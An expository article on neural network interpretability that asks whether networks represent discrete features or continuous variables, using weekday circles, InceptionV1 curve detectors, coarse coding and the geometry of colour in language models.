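# Do neural networks represent discrete properties or continuous variables?

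## What counts as a feature, a manifold and a variable

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its internals. Recent work has mostly used the feature as its unit of description. A feature is a property that an input either has or lacks, such as "this text is in Arabic" or "this animal has floppy ears", and that the network represents along one direction in its internal space.

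Some things that networks represent are hard to describe as properties that are either present or absent. Researchers have found that certain language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, numbers on a helix, and the count of characters in a line of text along a curve. A weekday or a number takes one of many values, and a network might represent it as many separate properties or as one variable. We need some vocabulary and a few methods to tell which.

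### Activations and directions

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers called an activation. A language model has a separate activation for each position in the text at each layer. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, each activation has 768 numbers. These numbers specify a point in a 768-dimensional space, which is why much of the field's vocabulary is geometric. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, each layer adds its output to a vector called the residual stream, which later layers read.

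A direction is a line through activation space, so one number gives an activation's position along it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the usual reading, that this position reflects how salient a property is in the input. More generally, under the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode properties as directions, and an activation is a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength of its property. The hypothesis is appealing partly because of word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

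The linear representation hypothesis has become very popular but remains imprecise. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year, and found that a large share assume the hypothesis to justify their methods. The survey separates a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Several studies have found counterexamples to the strong version. The weak version is so hard to refute that Lee and colleagues doubt it should be called a hypothesis.

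A language model plainly deals with more than 768 properties, and the superposition hypothesis explains how it could fit them in. A space with many dimensions can hold far more *almost* perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, and since any one input involves only a few properties, those properties interfere with one another only a little.

### Methods for reading and changing activations

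A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Its training penalises both the approximation error and the number of directions used. Anthropic's researchers used this method to find a direction in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they increased its strength, the model wrote more about the bridge.

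An SAE needs no labels, but it builds in an assumption by describing every activation as a list of strengths, one for each direction it has learned. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that an SAE is likely to represent a circle with many directions spread around it. Two directions would be enough to span the circle, but both would have to be active at nearly every point, and the sparsity penalty discourages that. Finding one SAE direction per weekday therefore doesn't show that the network itself represents the weekdays as separate properties.

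A probe is a simple model, often a linear one, that researchers train to read a chosen label or quantity from activations. Its results depend heavily on which label they choose. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone scored only 62 to 75%, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The network had encoded the board relative to the player to move, which the researchers had not looked for at first.

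Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which a set of points varies most, and it is the usual way to plot points with hundreds of dimensions on a page. Elman used it in 1991 to follow the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

In the remaining two methods, the researcher changes an activation and observes how the output changes. This gives evidence about what the network uses, not only about what can be read from it. Patching replaces part of the activation, typically with the matching part from a run on another input. Steering adds a vector to the activation. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) compute a steering vector in a common way. They average the activations over texts that express a concept, subtract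 the average over texts that do not, and scale the difference to length one. They then add a multiple of this vector to the residual stream.

Probes and steering vectors are different kinds of objects, even though both are stored as lists of numbers of the same length. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain why in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If we stretch activation space along one axis and adjust the next layer to undo the stretch, the network computes exactly what it did before. The steering vector stretches with the space, but the probe has to shrink along that axis to give the same reading. So the direction that best reads a property need not be the one that best produces it.

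### Three ways to write "it is Wednesday"

Suppose a network has to represent that it is Wednesday. The three formats below carry this information equally well, but they differ in what a later layer can extract from them with simple operations, mainly weighted sums and thresholds.

If a network represents the day of the week with seven on/off features, one per day starting with Monday, then Wednesday is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). One weighted sum is enough to test whether the day belongs to any given group. For example, the sum of the first, third and fifth numbers is 1 if the day is Monday, Wednesday or Friday, and 0 otherwise. But every day is equally far from every other, so the representation doesn't place Thursday next to Wednesday. To add zero to six days to a given day, with the number of days represented in the same format, the network has to handle all 49 combinations separately. A state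 with Wednesday and Thursday both half on would most naturally mean uncertainty between the two days, and there is no obvious way to represent a moment that falls between them.

The scalar format represents each day as a fraction of a week, starting with Monday at 0, so Wednesday is 2/7 and Sunday is 6/7. This makes order and distance easy to compute. Wednesday comes before Friday because 2/7 is less than 4/7, and moving two days later adds 2/7. But the scalar doesn't wrap around at the end of the week. Sunday plus one day gives 1, which another step has to reset to 0, and Sunday and Monday are furthest apart even though they are neighbours in time. Checking whether the day is Wednesday also takes two thresholds, because a single threshold can only split the week into an earlier and a later part.

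On a circle with Monday at 0°, each day lies 360/7, or about 51.4°, further round. Wednesday sits at 102.9°, with coordinates (cos 102.9°, sin 102.9°), about (-0.22, 0.97). Sunday is now as close to Monday as Tuesday is. The test for Wednesday multiplies the current day's coordinates by Wednesday's and adds the two products. Wednesday scores 1, Tuesday and Thursday 0.62, Monday and Friday -0.22, and the weekend days -0.90. A threshold at 0.8 therefore picks out Wednesday, though the margin is thinner than in the on/off format, where every wrong day scores 0. One threshold can also separate the weekend from the weekdays, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days, because no straight line divides the circle that way.

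The advantage of the circle is in the arithmetic. "Two days later" is a rotation through 102.9° whatever the starting day. If the starting day is an angle *a* and the number of days to add is an angle *b*, then

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*

This takes four products instead of the 49 the on/off format needed, and no separate step to wrap around at the end of the week. For example, Wednesday plus six days is 102.86° + 308.57° = 411.43°. That is one full turn plus 51.43°, the angle for Tuesday.

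### Manifolds and their two dimensions

A representation manifold is a curve or surface in activation space on which the activations for the values of one concept lie. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) defines it as the set of points reached by a continuous map that sends each value the concept can have to a different point in activation space. An interval of values gives a curve, a circle of values gives a loop, and a rectangle of values gives a sheet.

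A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on it, which is one for any curve, however much it bends. Its embedding dimension is the number of dimensions of the smallest flat subspace that contains it. A circle has intrinsic dimension one and embedding dimension two.

In real networks, a manifold often spans more dimensions than its shape seems to require. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) suggests a reason: each extra dimension lets a weighted sum compute more functions of the concept. For example, suppose the days of the week lie on a circle, and we add to its two coordinates the cosine and sine of twice the angle and of three times the angle. The days still lie on one closed loop, with an intrinsic dimension of one, but the loop now spans six dimensions. One weighted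 sum and one threshold can then pick out any group of days, such as Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

The seven days are now all equally far apart, as they were in the on/off format, so the two sets of points are identical up to size and position. Seven separate on/off features and seven positions on a smooth loop can therefore be the same seven points, and we can't distinguish the two cases by measuring those points alone.

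Cowley and colleagues hypothesize instead that the extra bends arise because a domain takes its shape partly from other domains the model has to compare it with. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, they compared words for states of water with Celsius temperatures. The distances among the steps from colder to warmer followed a similar pattern in both domains (a rank correlation of 0.62, against 0.31 for shuffled labels), although matching steps pointed in nearly unrelated directions. This result fits the hypothesis but does not show that such comparisons cause the curvature.

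### Why a circle can be linear

Chris Olah of Anthropic, whose team had helped to popularize the linear representation hypothesis, argued that a circular feature does not by itself refute it. In a 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, prompted by the work of Engels and colleagues, he wrote that his team's earlier definition had conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Linear behavior means that the network represents two features together by adding their vectors, and represents a feature more intensely by scaling up its vector. Olah thought this second claim was much deeper, and a multidimensional feature can satisfy it.

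Scaling restricts the geometry by turning each point on the circle into a ray from the origin. Wednesday at half strength, (-0.11, 0.49), is still Wednesday. If the circle lies off to one side of the origin, the rays form a cone with its tip at the origin; if the circle is centred on the origin, they fill a flat disc. Moving along a ray changes how strongly the day is present, while moving around the cone or disc changes which day it is.

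The scalar format fails the same test. Halving Wednesday's value, 2/7, gives 1/7, which is Tuesday's, and Monday's value, 0, looks the same as no day at all. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls features that store a quantity as a coordinate along a direction "value-coding", and treats them as a possible exception to mathematical linearity. So the circle is linear in Olah's sense, while a number stored along a straight line fits that sense poorly. Engels and colleagues accept the distinction. Their circles are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and non-linear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

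### Points, manifold or encoded variable

Olah also granted that one can probably describe any multidimensional feature as a collection of one-dimensional ones. He thought continuity would favour the manifold. If a model represented "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, for example, that would be some evidence of a real continuum. This leaves three candidates for the unit an interpretation should recognise.

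On one view, each point on the circle is a feature, so Monday is one feature, Tuesday is another, and the circle is only the arrangement of seven related features. This view implies that a position between two days represents either a mixture of them or nothing, and that the network handles each day separately. It also needs to explain why the points lie in order. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* offers a possible explanation: ordered circles like that of the months can emerge when a network compresses and reconstructs one-dimensional features.

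*The manifold.* In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) want interpretability to treat geometric objects as basic units alongside directions. This assumes that positions between the known values mean something and that the shape itself matters to the computation. As evidence, they steered Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model, between centroids, which are mean activations over many inputs that share one value, such as all those about Wednesday. As they moved from Wednesday towards Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers shifted smoothly. This shows that the model uses this part of its activations, but it is weaker evidence for a continuum, because growing uncertainty between two separate days would also shift the probabilities smoothly. Bhalla and colleagues call the word "manifold" partly convention and "partly hope".

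Engels and colleagues offer a stricter test of whether a shape is one unit. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. A place fails the first condition because it splits into latitude and longitude, and a set of dog breeds fails the second if each breed has its own direction.

A feature can also be defined as the variable that an activation encodes, such as the day, the hue or the count. Modell and colleagues define a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, and they distinguish whether it is present in an input from the value it takes there. A yes-or-no property is then a feature with a single possible value. On this definition, the circle is one way of representing the variable, as decimal and binary are ways of writing the same number, and a network could represent one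 variable differently at different layers. The definition requires specifying which variable is encoded, what values it can take and how far apart they are, and a ring of seven points does not settle any of these. It also leaves open whether the values are continuous, since a variable with seven separate values gives seven separate points. Saying that a network encodes a variable in this sense is a weaker claim than saying it has a variable in the programmer's sense, a slot that can hold any value and that other operations can overwrite.

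### What the word "feature" is for

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers use "feature" to mean different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four: single neurons, directions, elements of an SAE's dictionary, and components of circuits (groups of parts that together carry out a task). *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes the vehicle, which is the thing inside the network, from the content, which is what that thing represents. The circle may be the vehicle and the day of the week the content, so one person could call the circle "the feature" and another could call the day of the week "the feature" without disagreeing.

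Researchers also use the word "feature" in different ways. They tend to define features as the primitives of the algorithm that the network implements, like the variables one would recover from a compiled program. In practice, they mostly mean any salient property of the input that the network represents and that they can manipulate to change the network's behaviour in a sensible way. In much theoretical work, the features are given, because the theorist supplies them as the input to a toy model.

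What counts as a feature of the weekday depends on the definition. If features are primitives, identifying them requires finding out how the network adds days, and there may be no single clean algorithm to find. A network that had memorised all 49 answers would have pairs of days as its units, one with a separate rule for each starting day would have the seven days, and one that added by rotation would have the coordinates of the circle. If a feature is a property one can manipulate, Wednesday counts whenever a researcher can swap it for Thursday and get the right change in the output, however the network adds days. In a toy model, the theorist chooses the features in advance.

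None of these uses is a mistake, and an account that treats each case separately can be good enough to check a model's behaviour on each day of the week. But it can't tell us what day falls a hundred days after Wednesday, because a memorised table of 49 sums has no entry for that. Treating each day as a 51.4° step around a circle gives the answer, Friday.

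## Curve orientation in a vision network and coarse coding

It is hard to tell whether a network's circle of weekdays is a continuum or seven points in a ring, because nothing obviously lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Curve orientation is an easier case because an arc can face any direction. A researcher can draw one arc at 60° and another at 61° and record how a network responds to each.

InceptionV1 is an image-classification network that Google researchers published in 2014. Some of its neurons respond to curves, although it was trained only to sort photographs into categories such as breeds of dog. A neuron here is a single number in the network's activations, and InceptionV1 computes it separately at every position on a grid laid over the image.

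### Ten neurons that respond to curves

The Circuits project, an early effort by Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and others to reverse-engineer InceptionV1 neuron by neuron, examined ten curve-detecting neurons in a layer called mixed3b. Each responds most strongly to arcs that face one direction, its preferred orientation. Orientation covers a full 360° because the top and bottom of a circle are different arcs, whereas a straight line looks the same after half a turn.

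A neuron's tuning curve plots its response against the orientation of an arc. For the curve detectors, this is a roughly bell-shaped bump around the preferred orientation. Neighbouring bumps overlap, so as an arc turns, one neuron's response fades while the next one's rises. The response of neuron 379, the most closely studied, falls to about zero once the arc is 45° from the preferred orientation.

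Many of the images that excite neuron 379 most are clocks, so it could be a clock detector. To check, the researchers ran an optimisation that adjusts the pixels of an image to excite the neuron as much as possible. It produced curves every time, even when they rewarded variety among the images. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, images with no curve and curves more than 45° from the neuron's preferred orientation, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. The four groups had clearly different levels of activation.

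Drawn arcs gave the cleanest test, because the researchers could vary one property at a time. Some simple drawings raised the response to 24 standard deviations above its average. The response depended strongly on orientation and hardly at all on colour or brightness, and the neurons responded to arcs with a wide range of radii. V-shaped angles excited them less than arcs did, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corner into an arc. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then built curve neurons by hand that approximated the learned ones across orientations and radii.

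Neuron 379 fires weakly far more often than strongly, and many of the images that weakly activate it show no clear curve. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its output when the researchers weighted images by activation. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and misfires. Tiny changes to a drawn arc could also shift the response by several standard deviations, so the smooth bumps describe the neurons' average responses better than their responses to individual images.

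A clean tuning curve can also suggest the wrong variable. In the next layer, neuron 406 looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responded, puzzlingly, at two other angles. The images that activated it showed the rims of cups and pans seen at a slant, so the researchers concluded that it was better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions.

### Filling the gaps

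The tuning curves of the ten neurons in mixed3b leave two wide gaps and some smaller ones in the circle of orientations. The layer's "double curve" neurons, each of which responds to arcs at two very different orientations, partly explain these gaps. The superposition hypothesis would lead us to expect neurons that respond to two unrelated things.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on five early layers of the network. In mixed3b, she trained on the group of neurons where the known curve detectors are concentrated. She tested the SAE features on drawn arcs, as the Circuits researchers had tested the neurons. Some features closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to orientations that no single neuron covered.

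The SAE also split one of the double curve neurons, mainly into one feature for each of its two curves and a leftover double curve feature. Gorton suspected the leftover was a failure of the SAE. When she raised the penalty that discourages the SAE from using many features at once, the leftover shrank and the two single-curve features grew, which supports her suspicion. She presents all of these as early examples and does not claim a systematic survey of the network.

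The new features show that combinations of neurons cover orientations that single neurons miss. They don't show that each orientation is a separate feature. Engels and colleagues argued that an SAE is likely to spread many directions around a loop even when the loop is better treated as one feature. If orientation is one continuous variable, the directions should follow a closed loop in activation space, in order of orientation. Gorton measured how each feature responds, but not how the directions are arranged. Goodfire, an interpretability company, does cite 2024 work by Gorton as part of its evidence that networks contain curved geometric structure.

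### Value units and variable units

In 1981, long before SAEs, the computer scientist Dana Ballard distinguished two ways a network of simple units could store a quantity. A *value unit* stands for one value, and its activity expresses confidence that this value is correct. A *variable unit* stands for the whole quantity, and its activity encodes the value. For example, a variable unit for orientation would be a quarter active at 90° and half active at 180°.

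Confusingly, the "value-coding" features of *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* correspond to Ballard's variable units.

A network needs only one variable unit to cover the entire range. But the unit has the same weaknesses as the scalar format for weekdays: its activity can't also represent confidence, and 359° and 1° lie at opposite ends of its range. It also can't represent two values at once, so a network would need a second variable unit to record a second arc in the same place.

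Value units avoid these problems, but a network needs far more of them. Sullins (1985) shows in *Value Cell Encoding Strategies* that if each of *k* quantities can take *N* values, having a separate unit for every combination requires *N*^*k* units. Eight orientations and eight radii require 64. Walters analysed an intermediate class of units alongside the other two in *Properties of Connectionist Variable Representations*.

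Curve detectors are value units in that each has a preferred orientation, but their activity depends on both how clear the curve is and how closely its orientation matches the preferred one. A moderate response may mean that the arc is a poor example of a curve or a good example at a slightly different orientation. One detector's activity isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so a later layer has to combine several detectors.

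### Reading a curve at 60°

Suppose eight detectors have preferred orientations of 0°, 45°, 90° and so on up to 315°, and each tuning curve is a Gaussian (bell curve) with a standard deviation of 25°. A detector's response is then 1 when an arc matches its preferred orientation and 0.20 when the arc is 45° away. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements from InceptionV1.

The table shows how four of the detectors respond to three different arcs. The other four stay at or below 0.01.

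| Stimulus | 0° detector | 45° detector | 90° detector | 135° detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear arc at 60° | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Clear arc at 30° | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Fainter arc at 45° | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The 45° detector responds equally to the arcs at 30°, 45° and 60°, so its response doesn't distinguish them, but the responses of its neighbours do. The 0° detector is more active than the 90° detector for the arc at 30°, less active for the arc at 60°, and equally active for the arc at 45°.

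We can recover the exact angle from the two strongest responses. With Gaussian tuning curves of this width, the orientation is

67.5° − 13.9° × ln(*r*₄₅ / *r*₉₀)

where *r*₄₅ and *r*₉₀ are the responses of the 45° and 90° detectors. For the arc at 60° the ratio is about 1.72, its logarithm is 0.54, and the formula gives 67.5° − 7.5° = 60°. A fainter arc at 60° would lower both responses by the same factor, leaving the ratio and the answer unchanged.

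Weighted sums, which a network layer computes most easily, do nearly as well. If we multiply each response by the cosine of the detector's preferred orientation and add the results, then do the same with the sine, we get a point in a plane at about (0.64, 1.09), in the direction 59.5°. For other orientations the error is at most about 0.6°. The point's angle gives the orientation, and its distance from the origin grows with the strength of the responses, as in Olah's account of a circular feature.

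These two sums give a circle, but the eight responses don't lie on one. If we treat the responses as the coordinates of a point in eight-dimensional space, the point traces a closed loop as the arc turns through 360°. The best-fitting plane accounts for only 54% of the loop's variation. The loop bends in and out of this plane because narrow tuning curves that keep nearby orientations distinct require more than two dimensions.

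### Coarse coding

Each detector in the example responds to a wide range of orientations, but together they determine an arc's orientation to within a degree. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) gave a general argument for using broad, overlapping units, a method they called coarse coding.

They begin with a dot on a plane and units that can only be on or off. One group of units could represent the dot's horizontal position and another its vertical position. The accuracy is then proportional to the number of units, but if there are two dots, four units come on and nothing indicates which horizontal position goes with which vertical one. Another option is to divide the plane into small zones that don't overlap and give each zone its own unit. That removes the ambiguity but requires many more units for the same accuracy. A hundred units make a ten-by-ten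 grid, which distinguishes only ten positions along each side.

Coarse coding gives each unit a large circular zone of radius *r*, with the centres scattered at random so that the zones overlap. Hinton and colleagues define accuracy as the number of different patterns of active units that appear as the dot moves a fixed distance along a straight line. The pattern changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone. A zone lies on the dot's path if its centre is within *r* of the line, and the dot crosses its edge twice, on entering and on leaving. These centres lie in a strip of width 2*r*, so their number is proportional to both *r* and the number of units, *n*. Accuracy is therefore proportional to *nr*.

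With more than two dimensions, the strip becomes a cylinder around the line. Its length is fixed, and its cross-section has *k* − 1 dimensions, so the volume is proportional to *r*^(*k*−1) and

accuracy ∝ *n* × *r*^(*k*−1)

Hinton and colleagues give the example of an edge segment in three-dimensional space, which takes six numbers to describe. Doubling the radius of the zones makes the encoding 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate with the same number of units. Equivalently, according to course slides from the University of Toronto, an encoding with zones *r* times as wide needs *r*^(*k*−1) times fewer units to reach the same accuracy, where *k* is the number of dimensions.

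When *k* is 1, the exponent is 0, so the radius drops out. A zone on a line is an interval, which has two ends however long it is, so *n* units give at most 2*n* places where the pattern changes. The same holds on a circle. If our eight detectors were either on or off, they could divide the 360° into at most sixteen segments of 22.5°. Zones 67.5°, 112.5° and 157.5° wide all put the boundaries in the same places, and only the number of active detectors differs. The arc at 60° falls in the segment from 56.25° to 78.75° each time.

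So if curve detectors encode only orientation, coarse coding as Hinton and colleagues analysed it doesn't explain why they overlap. The detectors' graded responses explain more, because overlap allowed us to compare the levels of neighbouring detectors in the example, which we couldn't do if each detector were only on or off. Hinton and colleagues noted that similar arguments hold for units with several levels of activity, but they ruled out unlimited precision because a single unit could then carry an infinite amount of information.

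A curve also has a position in the image, which takes two numbers, and a radius, which takes one. With orientation, that makes *k* equal to 4, so doubling the width of the zones in every dimension would improve accuracy eightfold. This is only a rough guide to InceptionV1, because the derivation assumes that the centres are scattered at random, whereas InceptionV1 repeats the same detectors at every position on the grid.

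Hinton and colleagues also give two conditions for coarse coding to work. The first is that the encoded items must be sparse, because a broadly tuned unit can't distinguish between several items in its zone. If arcs at 45° and 90° appear in the same image patch and the responses add, the weighted sums give a single arc at 67.5°, which isn't in the image. Each curve detector is active at only about a tenth of image positions, so this error is less likely but still possible.

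The other condition is that the right response to a value is roughly the average of the right responses to its neighbours. Similar values activate similar sets of units, so they tend to have similar effects on later layers. Broad detectors would therefore help little if a layer had to do one thing at 45° and something unrelated at 50°.

### Is "a curve at 45°" a feature?

Hinton and colleagues used the word "feature" in a way that covers both answers. For them a feature has a type, such as a line segment or a corner, and a value for each of its continuous parameters, such as position and orientation, so it is a point in the space of possible instances of that type. "A curve at 45°" is therefore a feature and also one of many points along the orientation axis. Researchers still disagree about whether an explanation of the network should use the point or the axis as its unit.

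The argument for treating the detectors as separate properties is partly that each is a neuron with its own weights, so a neuron in the next layer can respond to one and ignore the others. Separate detectors can also represent things that a single orientation can't. A complete circle contains arcs facing every way, so all eight detectors respond about equally, and the weighted sums that recovered 60° cancel to roughly zero. Anyone who read only the angle would miss the circle, even though the eight responses show it clearly.

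Other evidence suggests that curve orientation is a continuous variable in which 45° has no special status. An arc at 60° has its own orientation and does not reflect uncertainty between 45° and 90°, and Gorton's SAE found detectors at orientations that no neuron preferred. One tuning curve, shifted to different preferred orientations, roughly describes the whole family. If the detectors were separate features, it would be a coincidence that they are rotated copies of one another. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes another family in InceptionV1, which responds to a change from fine to coarse texture and also covers the full 360°. It would be odd for unrelated features to line up this way in two families.

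Recent work on other networks mostly favours treating such families of features as continuous variables. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) compare curve detectors to the features a language model uses to track its position in a line of text, and to place cells, which respond to particular locations in an animal's surroundings. They argue that in all three cases, discrete elements that each cover a range of values represent a continuous variable. Goodfire trained an SAE on artificial data containing spheres, rings and other shapes, and reports that no single feature captures a whole curved manifold but a group of features can reconstruct it. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun replace single directions with subspaces of several dimensions, and find that most concepts in the vision models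 they studied need more than one dimension. They don't test InceptionV1's curve detectors directly, but their results make it reasonable to expect that the curve family is one unit too.

Tuning curves alone can't show whether the network uses orientation as a continuous variable, because they record what excites a detector and not what later layers do with its response. To test the condition on neighbouring values, a researcher could replace the responses to an arc at 45° with those for 50°, 55° and 60° in turn, and check whether later layers change smoothly and end up in the state that a real arc at 60° produces. If they do, the network is using orientation as a continuous variable. If a later neuron depends on the 45° detector regardless of what its neighbours do, that detector should be analysed separately.

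For an image patch with one arc, orientation is better described as a continuous variable, with "a curve at 45°" as one of its values. If a patch has several arcs, the detectors record how much curve there is at each orientation, and an interpretation that allowed only one orientation per patch would lose that information.

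## Colour as a determinable with determinate shades

Specifying a shade of colour takes three numbers, for its hue (such as red or blue), its saturation (how vivid it is) and its lightness, whereas specifying an arc's orientation takes only one. Colour is also the standard example in a philosophical literature on how general properties relate to specific ones. That literature is about a century old and gives a fairly precise account of what a curve or surface in activation space might correspond to.

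### Determinables and determinates

The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson introduced the terms "determinable" and "determinate" in his *Logic* (1921). He called colour and shape determinables, and said that red and circular are determinates that fall under them. The terms are relative, so red is a determinate of colour but a determinable with respect to scarlet, which is one way of being red.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* lists the features that philosophers usually ascribe to the relation. Determinates at the same level of specificity exclude each other, so nothing can be red and blue all over at the same time. Whatever has a determinable also has some determinate of it, so a coloured thing must have a particular colour. Determinates of the same determinable can also be compared. Johnson pointed out that red differs more from yellow than from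 orange, and that colours vary along the dimensions of hue, brightness and saturation.

Red is not related to colour in the way a species is related to its genus. On the usual account, a species is its genus plus an independent property, so a human is an animal that is also rational. Red is not colour plus another property, because nothing remains of red once we take away its being a colour. In a network, the genus-species pattern would be a direction for "animal" added to a direction for "rational", and either could occur without the other. No direction could be added to one for "colour" in this way to give red.

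Disjunction also relates the general to the specific. "Red or round" is more general than "red", but red and round are not alike, and a ball can be both. Some philosophers nevertheless hold that colour is a very long disjunction of exact shades that resemble one another. Gideon Rosen argued against this in 2010 with the example of a person who has no concept of cerulean, a shade of blue. This person can still use the word "blue" competently and know a great deal about blue, which is hard to explain if thinking about blue means thinking about a list that includes cerulean. If a network represented colour as a disjunction, it would have a separate feature for every shade, and "colour" would be our name for the collection.

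### From properties to manifolds

*The Determinable-Determinate Relation* (Funkhouser, 2006) represents a determinable as a space whose axes are the dimensions along which its determinates vary. Each point in the space corresponds to a determinate that is as specific as possible. Red is a region of colour space, and scarlet is a smaller region inside it. One property determines another if both vary along the same dimensions, both have the same fixed features (as all triangles have three sides), and the first property's region lies strictly inside the second's.

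David Denby had proposed something similar in 2001, using metric spaces. A metric space is a set of points with a distance between every two of them. For Denby, a determinable consists of a metric space and a function that assigns each object to one point in it. This is very close to how Modell and colleagues define a feature of a neural network. The two definitions correspond as follows.

| Example | Philosophical term | Geometry |
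|---|---|---|
| Colour | Determinable | The whole manifold |
| Red | Determinate of colour, determinable of scarlet | A region of the manifold |
| One exact shade | Maximally specific determinate | A point |
| Hue, saturation, lightness | Dimensions of determination | Coordinates on the manifold |
| Red differs more from yellow than from orange | Comparability | Distance along the manifold |

The last row depends on a theorem by Modell and colleagues. They assume that each shade has its own direction in activation space, given by a unit vector, and that this direction changes continuously with the shade. They also assume that for nearby shades, the cosine similarity of the two vectors (the cosine of the angle between them) decreases smoothly with the squared distance between the shades. So for two shades a small distance *d* apart, the cosine similarity is about 1 − *cd*², where *c* is a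 positive constant. The squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2 × their cosine similarity, or about 2*cd*² here, so the straight-line distance is about √(2*c*) × *d*.

Any path along the manifold consists of many short steps like this one, so its length is √(2*c*) times the length of the corresponding path through the space of shades. If yellow is twice as far from red as orange is, the path along the manifold from red to yellow is also twice as long as the path from red to orange. Straight-line distances don't preserve this ratio. On a circle, a half turn is twice as long as a quarter turn, but the straight line between its endpoints is only 1.41 times as long.

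### Colour in language models

The theorem assumes that a network represents colour in this way. Early evidence on whether language models do comes from Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* They studied BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three language models that were widely used at the time and trained only on text. They compared the models' representations of colour words with CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours approximates how different they look to people. To place the words in CIELAB, they used a survey in which 51 people each named 330 colour chips.

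Abdou and colleagues compared the similarity of each pair of the 18 most common colour words in the model with its similarity in CIELAB. When the words appeared in matched sentences, the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA gave rank correlations of 0.24 and 0.23. These correlations are modest, but they were no longer significant when the researchers shuffled the colours. FastText, a much simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector, also reached 0.23. The researchers then trained a linear map to predict a chip's CIELAB coordinates from the model's representations, which worked much better. For BERT, the map explained 76 percentage points more of the variance than it did with shuffled colours. The same measure was 70 to 72 points for simple statistics about which words occur together.

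However, we can learn little from the linear map about shades between the colour words. The researchers represented each chip by averaging the model's vectors for the words that people had used for it. If half the people called a chip blue and half called it green, the averaging itself put the chip halfway between the two words. So the result shows that the words are in roughly the right places, but not that the model has its own position for blue-green.

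More recent models don't match human colour perception closely either. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) tested six models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, on colour descriptions in several languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, alignment with CIELAB stayed between 0.0 and 0.2, peaking in the early to middle layers and then falling sharply towards the output. Agreement between languages was higher, at 0.15 to 0.7. The paper concludes that the models learn a geometry of colour language, which languages partly share, rather than a geometry of colour perception.

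Their measure compares whole activations, averaged over all the words of a description. Some descriptions are phrases such as "garden's darkest night", so much of the similarity between two activations may have nothing to do with colour. A low score therefore doesn't rule out a small subspace in which the shades are well ordered. At the layers where alignment peaked, the models reached 96.7% accuracy on a colour classification task, so information about colour was present.

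Modell and colleagues looked for such a subspace. They used an OpenAI model that turns a text into a vector of 3,072 numbers, and gave it sentences stating the colour of an object. When they reduced the vectors to three dimensions with PCA, the colours formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel: red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange. The closed loop suggests that the model encodes hue rather than wavelength, which would give an open curve with red and violet at opposite ends. But distances along the loop matched distances between hues only roughly, and Modell and colleagues call the match "weakly plausible". They had also removed unsaturated and very bright colours beforehand, so the experiment could reveal little about the other two dimensions.

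Bhalla and colleagues found a second dimension of colour, lightness, in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model about 900 prompts, each containing a hex code and ending just before the name of the colour. A hex code is six characters that specify a colour on a screen, such as DC143C for crimson. The activations at the end of the prompts lay near a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface, on which hue forms a circle and lightness is another dimension.

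A surface has only two coordinates, so it can't give every combination of hue, saturation and lightness its own point. Either the model discards some differences in saturation, or the full manifold has a third dimension that the plot doesn't show. Modell suggests modelling colour as a cylinder, with a circle of hues and two further coordinates, or as a cube. On the cylinder, unlike on the cube, a grey with the hue red and a grey with the hue blue are different points, although they are the same colour.

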